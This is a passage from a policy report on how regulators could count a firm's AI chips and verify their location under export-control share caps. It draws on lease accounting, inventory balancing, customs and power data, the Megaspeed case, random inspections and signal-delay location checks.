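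Anthropic uses these chips and Broadcom carries much of the financial risk, but the vehicle owns them. An ownership count therefore excludes chips in Texas from Anthropic's domestic capacity.

The January 2025 rule would have caused more trouble for a financing vehicle that owned chips abroad. The vehicle itself would have had to apply for validated status, and the caps would have applied to its own total. A vehicle created to finance one site in Malaysia has all its chips there, so it could not have met the 7% limit unless its parents or subsidiaries owned far more chips elsewhere. An AI company that wanted to build there under universal status would have needed a large chip owner, probably a cloud company, to buy the hardware.

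Global Data Center Hub describes an approach called Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities that others operate for it. The filing lists Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. Some power and facility terms run for 20 years, while the equipment leases with Broadcom run for five, so a building can house several generations of chips.

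A building lease tells a regulator the address and perhaps a power limit, but not a TPP figure. For example, Cape Fear Advisors list a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky, where the number of chips will depend on what the tenant installs. A site abroad with a separate landlord, chip owner and operator would probably not qualify for the AI OVERWATCH Act's exemption, because no single trusted firm would have both ownership and control.

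Developers may set up some data centres of their own. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to do so. Owning the buildings would not change Anthropic's chip count unless it also bought the chips.

### Joint ventures and shareholders

In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% and Meta kept 20%. Meta agreed to lease the completed facilities. The venture covers buildings and long-lived infrastructure such as power and cooling. If Meta buys the chips for the site, all of them count as Meta's under an ownership rule, even though Meta owns only a fifth of the venture.

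Joint ventures that own chips are harder to count. Paragraph 6 of the BIS terms includes subsidiaries' chips but does not say how large a stake makes a company a subsidiary. If the threshold is more than half, neither partner in a 50/50 venture counts its chips, and if half is enough, both count all of them. Moving 1% of the shares from one partner to the other can therefore change whether a partner counts the entire data centre. The terms required firms to notify the government of joint ventures with companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, but not of ventures with partners in the Gulf.

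Which entity counts as a firm's parent can also depend on whether the test uses votes, board appointments or economic interest. Rijo reports that Amazon has capped its stake in Anthropic at 12%, which would not normally make it a parent. Anthropic's prospectus gives a company formed by its founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. The special shares that carry these powers give neither holder any economic rights. A test based on votes would therefore identify the founders' company as the parent, one based on board appointments would identify the trust, and one based on economic interest would identify neither.

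### Tests from accounting and emissions reporting

Accountants have long dealt with similar problems. In consolidated accounts, a parent includes everything belonging to the companies it controls, even if it owns only 60% of one. Control usually means holding a majority of votes. For many financing vehicles, US accounting rules instead assign control to a company that both directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's finances and bears a potentially significant part of its gains or losses. With leased chips, much may depend on who decides what happens to them when the lease ends. Forkast describes the chip-lease debt as off Anthropic's balance sheet, which suggests that Anthropic does not consolidate the vehicles.

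Lease accounting comes closer to measuring use. A company that leases an asset records a "right-of-use asset", which is the value of its right to use the asset during the lease. To count as a lease, the contract must cover an identified asset, and the customer must direct its use and receive nearly all the benefit. Dedicated servers can meet this test, but ordinary cloud capacity usually does not, because the provider can choose which machines run the customer's work.

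A drafter could borrow that distinction but would have to change some details. In many leases the lessor also keeps the asset in its own accounts, so it would again be counted twice. Companies may also leave leases of 12 months or less off the balance sheet, and the lease term generally ends at the point where both sides can terminate without a significant penalty. A contract like SpaceX's, at $15 billion a year but with 90 days' notice on each side, might therefore never appear as a right-of-use asset.

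The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate emissions, lets a company choose how to determine which emissions count as its own. Under equity share, it reports emissions in proportion to its economic interest in each operation. Under operational control, it reports all emissions from operations whose policies it has full authority to set, and counts none from other operations as its own direct emissions. A share cap could use either test, but it could not let the firm choose, because the firm would pick whichever gave the lowest share.

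These tests assign the chips in the earlier cases as follows.

| Test | Chips leased from a financing vehicle | Cloud chips rented by the hour | Chips owned by a 50/50 venture that one partner runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | The vehicle | The cloud provider | The venture |
| Consolidated accounts | Whoever controls the vehicle, if anyone | The cloud provider | Neither partner, if control is joint |
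| Owned plus right-of-use | The developer, and often the vehicle too | The cloud provider | The venture, plus anyone leasing dedicated chips from it |
| Equity share | The vehicle's shareholders | The cloud provider | Half to each partner |
| Operational control | The developer or the site operator | The cloud provider | The partner that runs it |

A hypothetical American developer shows how much the choice can matter. It owns 200 million TPP of chips in the United States and leases another 100 million there from a financing vehicle, and it runs all of them itself. In Norway, it leases 250 million TPP of dedicated servers run by a cloud provider. It also owns 60% of a joint venture with 100 million TPP in the Emirates, where its partner runs the chips and sells capacity to other companies.

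| Test | Home (million TPP) | Abroad (million TPP) | Share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned plus right-of-use | 300 | 350 | 53.8% |
| Use | 300 | 250 | 45.5% |
| Legal ownership, with subsidiaries | 200 | 100 | 33.3% |
| Consolidated accounts, if it controls the vehicle | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Equity share, leaving out leased chips | 200 | 60 | 23.1% |
| Operational control | 300 | 0 | 0% |

The developer fails the majority test only if the count includes both owned and leased chips. Counting chips by operational control gives a foreign share of 0%, because other companies run everything the developer has abroad. Operational control is a poor basis for a share cap because a firm could lower its foreign share by hiring contractors to run its foreign sites.

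### The records each test needs

To count chips by owner, a regulator needs purchase invoices, lists of serial numbers and a chart of the corporate group. It also needs bills of sale, because a sale and leaseback changes the owner without moving the chip. If the count follows consolidated accounts, the regulator also needs shareholder agreements, guarantees and the accountants' reasoning about who controls each vehicle.

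A lease test requires the lease contracts, with schedules of the machines they cover, because a balance sheet gives a lease's value in dollars, not TPP. To count by equity share, the regulator needs an up-to-date share register for every company that owns chips, since a sale of shares can immediately change two firms' totals. Operational control depends on hosting agreements and who has authority over the machines. Counting by use requires the provider's records of what each customer reserved or ran.

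Public filings will not contain all this information. Cape Fear Advisors found the details of the vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic spread across four other companies' filings. It also found a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The regulator enforcing the cap would need the power to demand contracts from lessors and landlords that are not subject to it. Some of them will be foreign, and BIS could make their cooperation a condition of the licence to ship the chips.

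Ownership seems the best default, because each chip normally has one legal owner and a sales record traceable to the manufacturer. An exception could assign a chip to a lessee that has exclusive use of it for more than a year. Both companies would report the serial number, and the owner could leave the chip out of its total only if the lessee had included it. Chips shared by several tenants would stay with the owner unless the rule divided them by metered use. To cover contracts like SpaceX's, the one-year threshold would have to count time already served and any extensions, whatever the notice period. Anthropic would then count the chips it leases from financing vehicles in Texas, and a developer that leased a dedicated hall in Norway for five years could no longer report that it had no chips abroad.

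## Counting a firm's chips and checking the count

Once a rule settles whose chips count, each firm must count its own, and the regulator must decide whether to believe the result. A large cloud company may keep chips in dozens of buildings and buy, move or scrap some of them every week, and the regulator will see almost none of this. The regulator can require the company to keep internally consistent accounts of its chips and compare them with records that others keep for their own purposes.

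### The reports due under the January 2025 rule

BIS's terms for companies with universal validated end user status included a fairly complete reporting system. Paragraph 10 required a twice-yearly "facility-specific chip accounting" covering the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. Besides the total capacity and the losses, failures, moves and resales already described, the company had to report the quantities and types of chips it had bought, re-exported, transferred and installed, and name the recipients of any transfers.

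Other paragraphs covered the months between reports. A company had to give 60 days' notice before building a data centre in a country it had not mentioned before. Paragraph 5 required the same notice for moving chips between countries, but only when the move used the authorisation. A company shipping chips back to the United States would probably not have needed the authorisation, so BIS might have learned of the move only from the next report, although it changes the share as much as a move in the other direction.

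The introduction to the rule gives a longer period of 180 days before the first delivery to each new data centre, so that BIS could add the site to its public list. The company could list a corporate address instead of the data centre's own, so outsiders could not have relied on the list to find the data centres.

Paragraph 16 required the company to check each delivery against an inventory on arrival and report thefts and losses within 30 days. Paragraph 11 required it to keep its records for five years, produce them on request and cooperate with audits of its records and buildings. Five years is short for checking a chip count, because a firm that bought A100s in 2020 may well still be running them in 2026. If the period runs from the date of each record, the firm could already have thrown away the invoices.

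The biggest omission in paragraph 10 is that it did not require serial numbers. If two companies each reported 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, BIS could not have told from the reports whether there were 10,000 chips or both companies had counted the same 5,000.

### The exception in paragraph 10(a)

Paragraph 10(a) also appears to contain a serious drafting mistake. It covers chips installed in all data centres except those in Macau, in countries under a US arms embargo, and in "countries not listed in paragraph (a)" of another supplement. That paragraph lists the United States and its 18 favoured allies and partners. Read literally, the last exception means the company would not have had to itemise its chips in Malaysia, India, Brazil or any other country to which the 25% and 7% caps applied.

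The word "not" in paragraph 10(a) is probably the error. Paragraph 12 uses almost the same phrase without "not" to describe the countries that are neither embargoed nor on the allied list. With that wording, paragraph 10(a) would have covered exactly the countries subject to the two lower caps.

The literal reading also makes little sense given other parts of the rule. Paragraph 10 applied to companies with national validated status too, and BIS set a quarterly limit on how much capacity each of them could hold in a country. Under the literal reading, a company with national status and all its data centres in India would have had no installed chips to report under 10(a). The rule's introduction also made companies with universal status responsible for staying within the share caps, so it is hard to believe that BIS meant to do without the figures.

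Paragraph 10(b) fills part of the gap by requiring a "breakdown" of the company's total capacity everywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries, so it covers the capped countries. But it does not specify whether the breakdown should be by country, building or chip model. Given only a TPP figure for each country, BIS could have calculated the shares but not checked them properly. For example, 36 million TPP in Malaysia could be 1,000 B200s or about 2,270 H100s, and an inspector would need to know which to look for.

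Deleting the "not" would have fixed only part of the problem, because 10(a) would then have left out the sites at home and in allied countries, which hold most of the total. If Congress passes the majority test and BIS reuses this paragraph, BIS would do better to require the model, quantity and serial numbers of the covered chips in all of the company's data centres worldwide.

### Balancing the inventory

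One count on its own is hard to test, but two counts six months apart can be tested against each other. The chips in the second count should be those in the first, plus the ones that arrived, minus the ones that left:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − removals

unaccounted for = expected stock − counted stock

Removals include transfers, resales, failures and losses. When the account covers a whole firm, transfers between its own sites should cancel out.

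Nuclear inspectors use the same method. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, divides nuclear plants into areas and has the operator compare its records with a measured inventory for each area, usually once a year. The agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for". In a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, the difference is rarely zero, because the measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant was 206 kilograms of plutonium short after about 25 years of operation. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Officials later cut the figure to 59 kilograms, attributing much of the rest to plutonium left in waste and to radioactive decay.

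AI chips are easier to account for than bulk nuclear material because they are whole objects with serial numbers. Nuclear inspectors count sealed fuel assemblies one by one, and the count should match the records exactly. The same is true of chips. If a count comes up 400 chips short, either a record is wrong or the chips are somewhere else. However, GPUs are easier to smuggle than plutonium because they emit no radiation that a detector at the gate could pick up.

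In this example of the balance, a hypothetical American firm with universal status has sites only in the United States and in Malaysia, where the 7% cap applies. For simplicity, all its chips are H100s, so its share of chips is also its share of TPP.

| | United States | Malaysia | Whole firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock on 1 February | 92,000 | 6,000 | 98,000 |
| Bought from suppliers | +12,000 | +600 | +12,600 |
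| Moved from the US to Malaysia | −1,500 | +1,100 | 0 |
| Failed, lost or resold | −2,500 | −200 | −2,700 |
| Expected stock on 1 August | 100,000 | 7,500 | 107,900 |
| Counted stock on 1 August | 100,000 | 7,500 | 107,500 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The American sites recorded sending 1,500 chips, but the Malaysian site recorded receiving 1,100, so 400 chips are missing from the accounts. An auditor who visited only one country would find nothing wrong, because each country's account balances. By the firm's count, Malaysia has 7,500 of 107,500 chips, or 6.98%. If the missing chips are in a warehouse near Kuala Lumpur, the true share is 7,900 out of 107,900, or 7.32%, and the firm is over the cap. If they never left Texas, the share is 6.95%. If someone has taken them to China, that is a more serious problem than exceeding the cap.

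The balance only works if the removals are genuine. The firm could remove the 400 chips from the table by falsely recording them as broken in transit. A regulator would want evidence for each write-off, such as a recycler's certificate or the manufacturer's record of a returned unit. It would also want to compare failure rates across countries. If a firm writes off 2% of its H100s every six months in most countries but 9% in one, the regulator should ask to see the broken chips.

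A firm that controls all the entries can still invent ones that balance, so the regulator needs records from outside the firm.

### Sales records and chip registries

The most useful outside records are those of the companies that make and sell the hardware, because these records can be used to confirm the receipts in the balance chip by chip. But Nvidia does not sell directly to every data centre. As Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) explains, companies such as Dell and Super Micro build the servers and sell them to data-centre operators, either directly or through intermediaries. Tracing a chip may therefore require records from the chipmaker, the server maker and one or more distributors. Fortune also cites a report that Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought.

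The January 2025 rule required both the exporter and the buyer in some sales to report to the government. One exception let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The exporter had to send BIS the buyer's signed certificate within 30 days of a shipment, and the buyer had to notify BIS when it reached the annual limit. Under another exception, companies that handled chips during manufacturing had to record how many entered and left each facility.

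A case in Shanghai shows how a seller's records can go out of date. Chinese documents list a 72-chip Nvidia Blackwell rack as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). A separate record lists another Blackwell server at the same facility and names the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte said it had shipped the server to Malaysia. Gigabyte's account and the Chinese records can both be accurate, but a regulator working only from Gigabyte's ledger would have counted the server in Malaysia.

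A chip registry would address this by tracking each chip after its first sale. Yonadav Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), as part of a system for verifying limits on AI training. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), proposed a registry with inspections of randomly chosen chips. In a version suited to share caps, the manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and model, and the registry would supply the TPP. Every sale, move between countries and disposal would add an entry. A chip would stay on the seller's account until the buyer accepted it, so in the example above the 400 missing chips would remain the responsibility of the American sites.

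The registry would also allow a check across all firms at once. If chipmakers have sold a million H100s and the firms together report 1,050,000, at least 50,000 of the reported chips are either counted twice or don't exist, and the serial numbers would show which firms to ask. The registry couldn't catch a firm that correctly reports owning a chip but misreports its location. Catching that requires a site visit or a reliable location signal from the chip. Buyers outside the system would also have no reason to register, so chips would tend to disappear from the registry once they were smuggled.

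### Customs data and company accounts

Customs records cover every declared border crossing, and the exporting and importing countries usually both record a shipment, so their figures can be compared. Juniewicz made this comparison for the research group Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were AI servers at $35,000 per chip, it would represent about 91,000 chips.

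That assumption is doubtful because the customs category includes ordinary servers. A mismatch can also have innocent causes. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through a trader in Hong Kong can appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's figures as an export to Hong Kong. Smuggling would produce the same pattern, as Juniewicz's title indicates, but the totals cannot show which firm was involved or whether the servers contained chips covered by a cap.

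For a single firm, a regulator would need the individual customs declarations, which give the importer, the value and usually some description of the goods. They are good evidence that chips entered a country but much weaker evidence that the chips stayed, because anyone smuggling them out is unlikely to declare the export honestly.

Company accounts offer a rough check on the share itself. American accounting rules generally require listed companies to disclose how much of their long-lived property is at home and how much is abroad. If a cloud company tells investors that 40% of its property and equipment is abroad, but tells BIS that only 15% of its TPP is, BIS has a good reason to ask why. The company may have a good explanation, because the accounts also cover land, buildings and cables, and because the company writes down a chip's value over several years, while the chip's TPP stays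 the same until it is scrapped.

### Electricity, permits and satellite images

Sales and customs records show which chips a firm received, and electricity use gives some idea of what it is running. Nvidia rates its standard server with eight H100s at about 10.2 kilowatts, and the B200 equivalent at about 14.3. A site with 10,000 B200s has 1,250 such servers, which can draw about 17.9 megawatts at full load. If cooling and other equipment add 30%, the site needs about 23 megawatts.

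Comparing a firm's reported chip count with a site's power supply works best for catching a firm that claims too many chips. For example, 50,000 B200s would need about 89 megawatts for the servers alone. If a firm reports that many in a building with a 40-megawatt grid connection, most of them are not running there unless the site has its own power plant.

A low electricity bill is harder to interpret, because an idle chip draws far less power than a busy one. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that the Malaysian government wants to use power consumption to detect missing GPUs, but warns that differences between a chip's rated and actual power, together with a lack of physical audits, could undermine the plan. A firm that has smuggled out half its chips could blame its low power use on slow business, or run other machines to keep its power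 use up.

The regulator can also learn little from power about which chips a firm has. The same 23 megawatts can run 10,000 B200s, with 360 million TPP, or about 14,000 H100s, with 222 million. The regulator would have to know the chip model to convert megawatts into a share of the firm's compute.

Outsiders can estimate how much power a site can use without access to its meter. Epoch AI published the first version of a database of very large AI data centres in November 2025. Its researchers use satellite images to find the cooling equipment around a building, then count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. That figure is close to the power the site can use, because nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. They compare the estimate with building and environmental permits and with company announcements, then use what is known about the site's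 chips to estimate its computing capacity.

The first version covered 13 large sites in the United States, which Epoch estimated held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Checking a share cap is harder because it requires counting all of a firm's sites, including the small ones abroad. Satellite images clearly show a campus in open country with its own cooling plant, but they don't show a few hundred servers on one floor of a shared building in Kuala Lumpur, or who owns them.

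The errors also build up at each step. Operators install spare cooling, so total cooling capacity can overstate the power in use, and a building that is ready to run may still be half empty. Even if the power estimate were exact, confusing H100s with B200s would throw off the 23-megawatt site's TPP by 138 million. Estimates like these can help a regulator choose which sites to question and can expose a large exaggeration, but they are too rough to tell 6.9% from 7.1%.

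### Why sites at home need checking

If a regulator enforcing a limit on foreign capacity checks only foreign sites, how much it would miss depends on the cap. Suppose a firm has 1,000 million TPP, including 80 million in a country capped at 7% of the total. To report 7% instead of 8%, the firm could leave out about 680 of its H100s in that country, or report its foreign chips correctly and invent about 9,000 H100s at home in the United States.

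Under a 7% cap, inventing a chip at home lowers a firm's reported foreign share only about a thirteenth as much as hiding one abroad. Under the majority test, the two have the same effect. A firm with 520 million of its 1,000 million TPP abroad can get down to 50% by hiding 40 million there or by inventing 40 million at home. A regulator that checked only foreign sites would miss the invented chips.

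Invented domestic chips leave less evidence for an inspector to find than hidden foreign ones, because a hidden cluster needs a building, power and staff who might talk, while an invented one exists only in the firm's records. Inspectors can detect the invention by asking for evidence that real chips would have produced: serial numbers that match the manufacturer's sales to the firm, enough electricity use to run the chips, and tax records. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, taxes the computer equipment inside them, so operators have to declare what it cost. A firm that invented servers there would have to pay tax on them or explain why its tax declaration differs from the chip count it gave inspectors.

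A firm could keep obsolete A100s unplugged at home to keep its total up, and these checks would not expose them because the chips are real. The regulator can apply the rule on uninstalled and retired chips to these A100s only if the report lists them separately from the chips in use.

### The Megaspeed case

The best-known attempt to compare a company's chip imports with its visible capacity concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that started in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed was not subject to a share cap, but American officials wanted to know whether it had sent chips on to China. Like a regulator checking a share, they had records of the chips that had arrived and needed to find out where those chips were.

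Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* cites Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showing that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs, with more than half of the total from the Blackwell line. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, US officials noticed that these volumes did not match the capacity of the company's disclosed data centres.

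At Nvidia's server ratings, 136,000 GPUs would need between 173 megawatts (all H100s) and 243 megawatts (all B200s), excluding cooling. If a company's known sites could supply only 100 megawatts to their servers, they could run at most about 78,000 of those chips at full load, leaving roughly 58,000 or more unaccounted for.

The missing chips could have gone to China, but they could also be in undisclosed data centres or in storage waiting for power. The company might also have resold some legally. Figures taken from two countries' import records can double-count servers, because one that enters Malaysia and later moves to Indonesia can appear in both. The gap shows that the public information is incomplete, which gives a regulator good grounds to demand the company's own records.

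Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* reports that BIS officials inspecting Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024 found Nvidia servers still in their crates. The article suggests the servers might have been awaiting re-export. They could also have been waiting to be installed, if Megaspeed had bought chips faster than it could power them. If the inspectors recorded the serial numbers, a second visit could show whether the same servers had since been installed.

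In November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice Departments took the unusual step of describing their investigation of Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Commerce opened the investigation after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected it in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

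Malaysia's trade ministry said that Megaspeed's local affiliate imports its own servers and uses them in rented data centres, Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. According to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), the ministry and Malaysian customs are trying to account for removals by checking whether any of the imported chips later left the country.

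On 23 November 2026, BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which in effect bars them from buying American chips. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were involved, or would become involved, in diverting chips, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not claim in the rule that a diversion had occurred. BIS could act on a risk without establishing how many chips were missing, but finding that a firm had 8% of its capacity in a country with a 7% limit would require measuring that share.

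Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and told reporters that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". Nvidia said there was no evidence of its chips being smuggled into China, according to a New York Times investigation that appears in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Singapore's investigation was still open in late November, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

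Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to review its compliance with export controls and make an inventory of its GPUs (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) describes this as a "comprehensive census". The inventory could establish much about how many chips Megaspeed has and where they are if the lawyers record every chip's serial number and location, and if investigators can compare the list with Nvidia's sales records and inspect a sample of the machines. A total of 136,000 without serial numbers would be very weak evidence, even though it would match the customs figure.

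## Checking that chips are in the reported country

A firm can count its chips correctly and still report some of them in the wrong country. Inventories, power data and satellite images may make a regulator suspicious, but they seldom show where a particular chip is. To find out, the regulator can send someone to inspect the chip, or measure how long the chip takes to respond to a signal.

### Inspecting a random sample

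An inspector does not have to look at every chip. Suppose a fraction f of the chips on a firm's list are not where the firm reports them. A randomly chosen chip is in its place with probability 1 − f, and n such chips are all in place with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 59 at random has a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing, because the chance that all 59 are present is 0.95^59, or about 4.9%. Detecting a smaller shortfall takes a much larger sample.

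| Share of listed chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Fleet size makes almost no difference, so 59 checks work about as well for 500,000 chips as for 5,000. A clean result does not rule out a smaller shortfall. If 1% of the chips are missing, 59 checks will fail to find any of them more than half the time.

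The closer a firm is to its limit, the smaller the shortfall the regulator needs to catch. Suppose an American firm under the majority test has chips of only one model and reports 45% of them abroad. The true figure can exceed half only if at least 9% of the chips on its domestic list are in other countries. An inspector needs to check 32 chips from that list for a 95% chance of finding one that is abroad. If the firm reports 49.5% abroad, it would exceed the limit with only 1% of the domestic list in other countries, and the inspector needs to check about 300 chips.

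If the firm has several chip models, the inspector should select chips with probability proportional to their TPP, so that a B200 is about seven times as likely to be selected as an A100. The fraction f then becomes the missing share of TPP, which is what the rule limits. Financial auditors often sample invoices by dollar value for the same reason.

Sampling from the firm's list will not find chips that the firm has left off it. A firm that hides 680 H100s in Malaysia can still pass this check if every chip on its Malaysian list is in place. The inspector also has to pick racks at random, read the serial numbers and look them up in the list. This covers only the buildings that the inspector knows about.

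The formula assumes that the inspector chooses chips at random from the whole list. In practice the chips are spread over dozens of buildings, and inspectors may prefer to check many chips at a few sites, which is not a random sample of the list. If all the missing chips are listed at one site out of 20, and the inspectors visit five sites at random, they have a 25% chance of visiting that site, however many chips they check at each one. The inspection must also come with too little notice for the firm to bring in chips from elsewhere.

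Finally, the inspector must be able to tell that a chip is the one on the list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 smuggling case in which US prosecutors alleged that the defendants had shown inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers. The paper recommends that inspectors check that the equipment runs and look for signs of tampering on the labels. For a stronger check, inspectors can use the serial number as a first screen and then verify the running chip's identity cryptographically.

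Visits also take staff, and BIS has few. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that private auditors accredited by BIS could do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. They also describe two cheaper substitutes. In a video walkthrough, an auditor tells the data centre's staff over a live link which racks to open. The auditor also asks them to do something unscripted, such as holding up a code, because AI can now generate convincing live video. In a return request, the regulator names some serial numbers and the owner must send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already swap out failed chips, so the burden would be small. In one study of 1,056 GPUs, the operator replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

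However, a 48-hour deadline is too long for some share caps. If a firm reports a chip in Singapore but keeps it in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, the firm could drive it to the embassy in Singapore before the deadline. The firm would still have to get the chip through customs, which might leave a record.

### Timing a signal

Satellite positioning might seem the obvious way to locate a chip from a distance. But the signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. They are also easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites an attack that cost its inventors about $200. The report recommends measuring delay instead. The basic procedure has five steps:

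1. A trusted server, whose location the regulator has confirmed, sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which shows which chip produced it, and notes how long the reply took.
4. The server repeats the exchange, perhaps 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, since congestion can slow a signal but cannot speed it up.
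5. The server converts that time into a maximum distance. If several servers do this, the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap.

The challenge changes every time, so the owner cannot reuse an old reply. The signed reply is a form of device attestation, in which a chip makes a cryptographically signed statement about its identity and state. An unsigned design paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds that most GPUs cannot run the exchange by themselves, so the server's central processor has to pass on their signed replies. The owner also has to let the challenges through its firewall.

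The distance follows from the speed of light:

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the limit to 150 km.

IAPS gives an example with real network timings. A signal takes about 9.33 milliseconds to travel from a server in Osaka to a data centre in Tokyo and back. A chip that responds this quickly is at most 933 km from Osaka, so it can't be in China. If the owner resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip takes about 48.5 milliseconds. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes both Japan and most of China, so the regulator has a reason to investigate.

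If the signal is assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the 9.33-millisecond reply allows a distance of about 1,400 km, which just reaches Shanghai. This is a safer assumption than the speed of light in fibre, because an owner might use a faster radio or laser link, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. However, it makes the circles 50% wider, so the check would fail to confirm the locations of many correctly reported chips. In IAPS's informal trials with real timings, this seemed likely to happen in perhaps more than half of cases.

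### Why a slow reply proves little

A quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away, because the signal may have taken a roundabout route or the owner may have delayed the reply. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. Light in fibre can reach the farthest point on Earth, about 20,000 km away, and return in 200 milliseconds, so a reply slower than that does not rule out any location.

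A regulator should therefore ask the firm to prove where each chip is, rather than try to prove that the chip isn't somewhere else. Under the majority test, a chip would count as domestic only if it answered an American server quickly enough. A chip in Malaysia could not pass, because a signal would take about 100 milliseconds to travel from Virginia to Malaysia and back, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip that existed only in the firm's records would also fail, because it would have no key to sign with.

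Counting chips that fail the test as foreign also removes the incentive to delay signals, because a delay can only make a domestic chip count as foreign. If chips that fail counted as domestic, a firm could slow the replies from its foreign chips until nobody could locate them.

Some chips that really are in the reported country will be unable to respond to a check. Chips in crates have no power or network connection. Nvidia's *Attestation* requires an H100 or later and a "confidential" virtual machine, a protected environment that the owner has to set up. A100s therefore could not be checked this way, although they would count towards the total under the January 2025 thresholds. Google and Amazon would need to provide equivalent features for their own chips.

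Inspectors can check the chips that the delay checks don't cover, and they need far fewer inspections than they would without the delay checks. Suppose an American firm reports 520 million TPP at home and 480 million abroad. The delay checks show that chips with 440 million TPP are at home. The other 80 million belongs to A100s and chips in storage. If more than half the firm's listed capacity were abroad, over 20 million of that 80 million, or over a quarter, would have to be in other countries. Inspectors would then have a 95% chance of finding a missing chip with 11 random checks, weighted by TPP. Without the delay checks, the missing chips could be any of those in the 520 million, and inspectors would need 77 checks at many more sites for the same chance.

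Neither method finds foreign chips that the firm has left off its list altogether. For that, the regulator still needs the manufacturers' sales records.

### Keys and servers

These checks assume that each chip's secret key stays inside the chip. If an owner could copy the keys of 680 chips in Malaysia onto an ordinary computer in Virginia, that computer could respond to the checks as if all 680 chips were in Virginia. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the relevant security features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, and that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might extract a key.

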